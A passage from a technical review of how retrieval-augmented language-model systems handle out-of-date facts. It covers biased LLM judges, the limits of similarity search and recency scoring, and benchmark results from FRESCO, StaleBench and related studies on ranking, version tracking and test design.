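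Lee and colleagues trace the problem to the judges' own knowledge. When they replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the loss on FreshQA from 32.8 to 21.5 points for random swaps and from 8.4 to 7.4 for plausible ones. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss for plausible swaps to 2.1 points but increased it slightly for random ones.

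Fast-changing facts were less affected than stable ones, probably because the judges knew them less well. The risk is therefore lower for questions about the latest film or award. It is higher when a fact changes after decades, as with *Chevron*, because the judge has probably learned the old version well.

Ahmed and colleagues could have had this problem because they used GPT-4o as their judge. They compared its labels with people's on 200 answers and found 92.5% agreement. Of the 97 answers that people considered up to date, GPT-4o accepted 95. They gave it both the old and the current answer for each question, which may have made it easier for it to accept the current one. A similar check in *BlindToChange* (2026), which tests whether AI agents notice changed facts, found that the judge and a person disagreed on only 6 of 800 labels.

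Evaluators can run the swap test on their own judge by replacing a sample of reference answers with plausible false ones and counting how many answers that match the false references the judge rejects. If the answers are numbers or names, a program can compare them with the key instead, as in ChurnBench, so the judge's earlier knowledge cannot affect the score.

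## Finding and ranking down out-of-date documents

A stale document can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one, so a RAG system should retrieve the current version and keep old ones from the model. Ordinary search is poorly suited to this.

### Why similarity search cannot pick the current version

Most retrievers use an embedding model to find the passages closest to the question. They usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for texts the model treats as equivalent and near 0 for unrelated ones.

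Suppose a collection contains two statements, one that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and one that he rides for TotalEnergies. If a user asks which team Sagan rides for now, both statements match the question about equally well because it doesn't name a team. Incidental differences in wording then determine which statement ranks first.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested how often similarity finds the current version of a real fact. For facts with two versions, it did so 48.2% of the time, compared with about half for a random pick. For facts with more versions, it did so 28.9% of the time, compared with at most a third for a random pick.

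Similarity is also a poor way to detect that a new statement replaces an old one. Yadav compared 98 pairs of statements and found that contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812 to the original, while restatements averaged 0.800. Changing a port number from 8000 to 8080 alters very little text, but a paraphrase can alter most of the sentence. At best, 67% of the pairs that a similarity threshold selected as restatements were restatements.

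### Signals that a document is out of date

Timestamps are the easiest signal to use for finding out-of-date documents. But they show when someone wrote or edited a page, and a page from 2015 may still be correct. Timestamps can also be wrong, as date-filtered searches for backtests have shown.

A period of validity, such as the start and end dates that Wikidata records for many facts, is more useful. Ordinary documents rarely have one, because a shop writing its refund policy does not know when the policy will change. A later statement of the same fact can supply the missing end date. For example, if a system reads that a 14-day refund rule starts in September, it can record that the earlier 30-day rule ends then, provided it recognises that both statements are about the same thing.

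A system can also estimate how quickly pages change. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, built FreshCache-Bench, a set of 8,072 web queries in five classes. They downloaded the pages that a search returned for each query, then fetched them again after about 1, 12 and 24 hours and 7 days. A program compared hashes, short codes that change if any of a page's main text changes. From the results they estimated a half-life for each class, the time by which half the pages have changed. The chance that a page has changed is then

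1 − 0.5^(age ÷ half-life).

The last column applies this formula to a page fetched one day ago.

| Class | Typical content | Half-life | Chance of a change after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless | History, definitions | 22 days | 3% |
| Slow | Company and policy facts | 16 days | 4% |
| Medium | Finance, news | 15 hours | 67% |
| Fast | Live scores, prices | 3 hours | 99.6% |
| Real-time | Traffic, weather | 30 seconds (assumed) | Nearly 100% |

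The two longest half-lives are extrapolations, because the last download came after seven days. The figure for fast pages is also uncertain. Many live scoreboards blocked the downloads, and in early results fast pages seemed to change less often than medium ones.

Mansoor and colleagues had a small language model judge 396 of the changes, and it judged that only 34.3% would make an earlier answer wrong. The others included changes to rotating banners and view counters, which helps explain how a page about a timeless fact can have a half-life of 22 days.

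A system can use half-lives to decide when to refresh its copy of a page. They don't help with an old page that its publisher no longer updates, because that page never changes. Asking the server whether a page has changed is not a reliable substitute for downloading it again, since only 11.3% of servers in a small live test confirmed that a page was unmodified.

### Adding recency to the score

A common way to favour newer documents is to add a bonus for recency to the similarity score:

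score = similarity + λ × d^age.

The bonus is at most λ and fades at a rate set by d, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.1, d is 0.9 and age is in months. One page is 24 months old and has a similarity of 0.82, and another is 1 month old and has a similarity of 0.78.

- Old page: 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.9²⁴ = 0.828
- New page: 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.9¹ = 0.870

The new page now comes first, which is right for a question about the current refund period. But for a question about when the shop opened, the old page may be the shop's own history and the new one a blog post that mentions the shop in passing. The scores are the same, so the formula puts the worse source first.

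The settings also determine which ages get clearly different bonuses. With d at 0.9, a five-year-old page gets a bonus of 0.00018 and a six-year-old page gets 0.00005. If a company last changed its chief executive five years ago, these bonuses are too small to put the page naming the current one first. A slower decay would help with that question but would barely separate this week's news from last month's.

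Settings that work well on one collection can fail on another. In *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, Grofsky (2025) tested a similar formula and found that settings that worked on artificial data never placed the newest entry in the top ten on a collection of 850,000 computer logon records. Giving recency more weight and shortening the half-life fixed this, though the test had only two queries.

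Grofsky also searched 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities. For four of five queries, the newest relevant description was not among the 50 most similar ones, so a re-ranker that received only those 50 could not have found it. Scoring the whole collection with a heavy weight on recency put the newest description in the top ten for three of the five queries, but the share of relevant results in the top ten fell from 84% to 68%. Five queries are too few to estimate rates.

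Sorting search results purely by date works badly. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) tested this on 130 questions about software settings and similar facts that had changed. Outdated answers fell from 36.1% to 0.8%, but overall accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 50.8%. The model attempted only 72 questions, probably because recent statements about other subjects had pushed out the relevant ones.

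### FRESCO and the cost of preferring new documents

An, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FRESCO*, tested how well re-rankers choose between versions of the same article. They searched Wikidata for facts with at least two dated values since January 2020, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's move from Juventus to Al Nassr. For each value, a program looked for a revision of the Wikipedia article from the right period whose infobox, the summary panel on the page, stated that value. They kept only facts with such revisions for both the latest value and an earlier one.

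Each of the remaining 3,658 facts became two questions, for a total of 7,316 queries. One question asks for the latest answer with a word such as "most recent", and the other implies this through the present tense. Every query comes with 51 dated passages, one of them correct. The 50 wrong passages are the closest matches from a larger pool. Some come from the current revision but do not answer the question, and others come from older revisions or a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Three people checked 200 queries, and their majority choice matched the labelled passage on 98.5% of them.

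The main measure is mean average precision. With one right passage per query, this is the average of 1 ÷ that passage's rank, multiplied by 100. A re-ranker that put the right passage first on half the queries and third on the other half would score about 67. The best of 19 re-rankers, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, scored 66.3 when the question asked explicitly for the latest fact. When the question only implied this, its score fell to 58.5 and jina-reranker-v2 led with 62.9.

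Of the passages that re-rankers wrongly placed above the right one, 84–98% were outdated. An and colleagues take this as evidence of a strong bias towards older passages, but they do not report what share of the 50 wrong passages in the pool was outdated. That share is probably high, because an article has one current revision and many old ones. If it were 90%, about 90% of the errors would be outdated passages even for a re-ranker that ignored dates. To show a bias, an evaluator would have to compare the share of outdated passages among the errors with their share among all the wrong passages in the pool.

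The comparison of methods for improving Qwen3-Reranker-8B is more informative, because An and colleagues also tested them on facts that do not change.

| Method | Changing facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM: adds a score for closeness in time | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| MRAG: separates the question's subject from its time limits | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| Further training on both kinds of question | 76.3 | 61.5 |
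| Rewritten instruction, best for changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Rewritten instruction, best for stable facts | 68.9 | 62.3 |

TempRALM, which works much like the recency bonus above, gained 15 points on changing facts and lost over 20 on stable ones. An and colleagues took the stable questions from an existing set and gave every question and passage a random date, so the dates carried no information and weighting them could only add noise. In a real collection the loss could be larger or smaller, depending on whether the older pages are better sources.

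MRAG gained as much and lost little, probably because it gives time less influence when a question doesn't mention it. The rewritten instructions did about as well without further training. A language model examined the re-ranker's mistakes, criticised the instruction and wrote new versions over ten rounds. The best version for changing facts tells the re-ranker to prefer the most recent relevant document.

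### When the right document comes first and the answer is still wrong

FRESCO scores only the ranking, while StaleBench also measures what a language model answers after reading the results. Murshed took 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team, and wrote each version as a sentence with its year stored separately. On the 468 facts kept for testing, the statement most similar to the question was out of date for 53.0% of queries.

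Taking the two most similar statements and putting the newer one first seemed to solve most of the problem, raising the share of queries with the current statement on top from 46.4% to 92.5%. The share rose less for the 45 facts with three or more versions, to 53.3%, because the newest version was often not among the two statements taken.

Murshed then gave the top five statements, without their dates, to two language models. The last two rows of the table are for systems that identify the person or organisation in the question and put the newest statement about that person or organisation first. One system keeps the old versions in the collection, and the other removes them.

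| System | Current statement first | Old and current versions both in top five | Qwen2.5 14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| Newest first, old versions kept | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Newest first, old versions removed | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

Qwen gave worse answers when the newer statement was put first than it did with plain similarity search. The last two systems returned the same top statement on every query, so a measure of the top result alone would score them equally. Qwen's accuracy differed by 65.6 percentage points between them, entirely because of the other four statements they returned.

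The order of results in the prompt explains much of this. Prompts usually list the best result first, which leaves the old version closer to the question, and Qwen tends to answer from whatever comes last. Given one old and one current statement, Qwen was right 85.0% of the time when the current one came last and 31.4% when it came first. Reversing the list raised the accuracy of the second system in the table from 32.9% to 70.3%. GLM-4.6 was much less sensitive to order, but its accuracy still fell sharply when old versions were present.

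Printing the year beside each statement removed most of the problem, raising the second system's accuracy to 95.7% with Qwen and 94.4% with GLM-4.6. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, the models mostly ignored the date on a single old document, so dates seem to help more when the model can compare two versions.

An evaluator who cannot test a full system can measure how often the top five results include both an old and a current version of a fact. This measure contradicted the models' accuracy in 2 of 42 comparisons between systems, while the share of top results that were current contradicted accuracy in 13. But a system could get a perfect score by deleting every version of a fact, so the evaluator should also report how often the current version is in the top five.

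### Overwriting old versions or marking them as superseded

When a newer version of a statement arrives, a system can overwrite the old one, or mark it as superseded and keep it but leave it out of ordinary searches. In Murshed's test, the two methods were equally accurate when the system reliably recognised statements of the same fact. Marking stored 995 statements, about twice the 467 stored by overwriting.

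Marking a statement as out of date, instead of overwriting it, lets the system undo mistakes. When a similarity threshold decided which statements were about the same fact, 73 of 995 new statements overwrote a different fact, and 26 facts disappeared entirely. Marking also lets the system answer questions about the past, including those in a backtest.

Marking statements as outdated helps only if the search uses the marks. Graphiti, an open-source memory system for AI agents, correctly marked most outdated statements in a test on 150 facts, but its default search returned them alongside the current ones. It ranked the current statement first on 34.7% of queries, compared with 46.0% for plain similarity search. Ranking unmarked statements above marked ones raised Graphiti's share to 83.3%.

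Overwriting normally works only if statements arrive in the order they became true, so it can fail when, for example, a company imports an old archive. When Murshed shuffled the order of arrival, a system that overwrote old statements fell from 97.2% to 47.2%. Re-ranking by date was unaffected by that change, but fell from 92.5% to 48.4% when the timestamps were shuffled instead. Overwriting only when the new statement has a later timestamp solves the problem with archives, but makes the system depend on timestamps, as re-ranking does.

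### The same fact under another name

Both methods require the system to recognise that two statements describe the same fact. Murshed made this harder by using a short form of the name after its first mention, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. The table shows how often the current statement came first with different methods of recognising and overwriting old versions.

| How the system recognises the same fact | Full names | Short forms |
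|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a list of full names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.6 decides | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Names that share three-letter sequences | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List of known short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Perfect recognition | 97.9% | 82.7% |

When GLM-4.6 failed, it usually treated two versions of one fact as separate facts. It rarely merged different facts. Unlike the methods that match names, it worked without a list.

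Even perfect recognition loses accuracy with short forms, because the question uses the full name and similarity search may miss a statement that uses a shortened one. Applying the three-letter method to the question as well raised its result from 71.4% to 83.1%. The method works for shortened names but cannot connect "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, which requires a list of nicknames. Murshed's questions always gave the subject's full name, so a question such as "who does he play for now?" would be harder.

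### Test documents that give the answer away

Yadav keeps labels such as "legacy" out of the test documents and requires the old and new versions to be identical except for the changed value. A program checks that the documents comply, so the order of arrival is the only clue to which version is current.

The values can still be a clue to which document is newer. When the retrieval system in Yadav's test could not decline to answer, it gave the old value least often for software versions. A higher version number is usually newer, so the model could guess. An evaluator can check for such clues by showing a model the old and new texts in random order, without dates, and asking which is current. If it does clearly better than 50%, the texts contain clues to their order.

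A test without labels like "deprecated" is a good way to measure whether a search system tracks time. It may understate how well the system handles real pages, because real documentation contains such labels and a search system should use them.

### Facts that return to an earlier value

Rossi rode for Yamaha until 2010, for Ducati in 2011 and 2012, and then for Yamaha again. If a test labels documents by date alone, a 2009 page that gives his team as Yamaha counts as out of date in 2015, even though its answer is correct. Murshed avoids this by checking whether the stated value is current, however old the statement is.

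Systems that replace old statements have more trouble when an old value reappears. Yadav gave such a system the old values of the 130 software facts and then the new ones, and it answered 98.5% of questions correctly. Adding the old statements again, as might happen when an agent rereads an old file, reduced accuracy to 10.8% because the system treated them as new changes. A rule against reinstating a retired value brought accuracy back up to 97.7%.

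The same rule would make the system miss a real return to an old value. When the system sees value A, then B, then A again, the right answer is B if the last statement came from an old file and A if someone restored the old setting. No fixed rule that uses only the values and their order can be right in both cases. The system needs evidence of the change itself, such as the record of the software update that restored the setting.

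Yadav added the rule after seeing the failure and tested it on the same 130 facts. None of those facts had really returned to its old value, so the 97.7% shows only the rule's benefit. A fair test would mix rereadings with real returns, so that a system that always keeps the latest value and one that never reinstates an old value would both lose points.

### Whether a retrieval test survives a changed collection

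The documents in a retrieval test also go out of date. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied 203 Stack Overflow questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. They collected the files of ten related software projects as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, the main LangChain project shrank from about 11,000 documents to 3,600.

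One language model had broken the answers into 640 key facts, and another checked which documents supported each one. All but one of the facts still had support in 2025, though much of the material had moved. The main LangChain project's share of the supporting documents fell from 50.9% in 2024 to 24.8% in 2025, while the share from projects such as LlamaIndex grew.

Kuissi and colleagues then ranked 14 retrieval methods on both collections and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is

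(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Fourteen methods make 91 pairs. The correlation was 0.978 for the share of relevant documents found in the top 50, meaning one pair swapped places. It was 0.846, or seven swapped pairs, for a measure that rewards placing varied, relevant documents near the top, and 0.692, or 14 swapped pairs, for the share of key facts covered by the top 20 documents.

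Kuissi and colleagues found the rankings this stable after making new relevance judgements for the 2025 documents. Under the 2024 judgements, a method would have lost points for missing files that no longer existed. An evaluator who updates a collection therefore has to repeat the relevance judgements but can probably keep the questions.

The check tested whether some document still supported each fact in the old answer. A fact supported by a document that describes an abandoned method would pass, even if a newer document in the same collection recommends something else. The result therefore does not show that the 2024 answers were still good advice in 2025.
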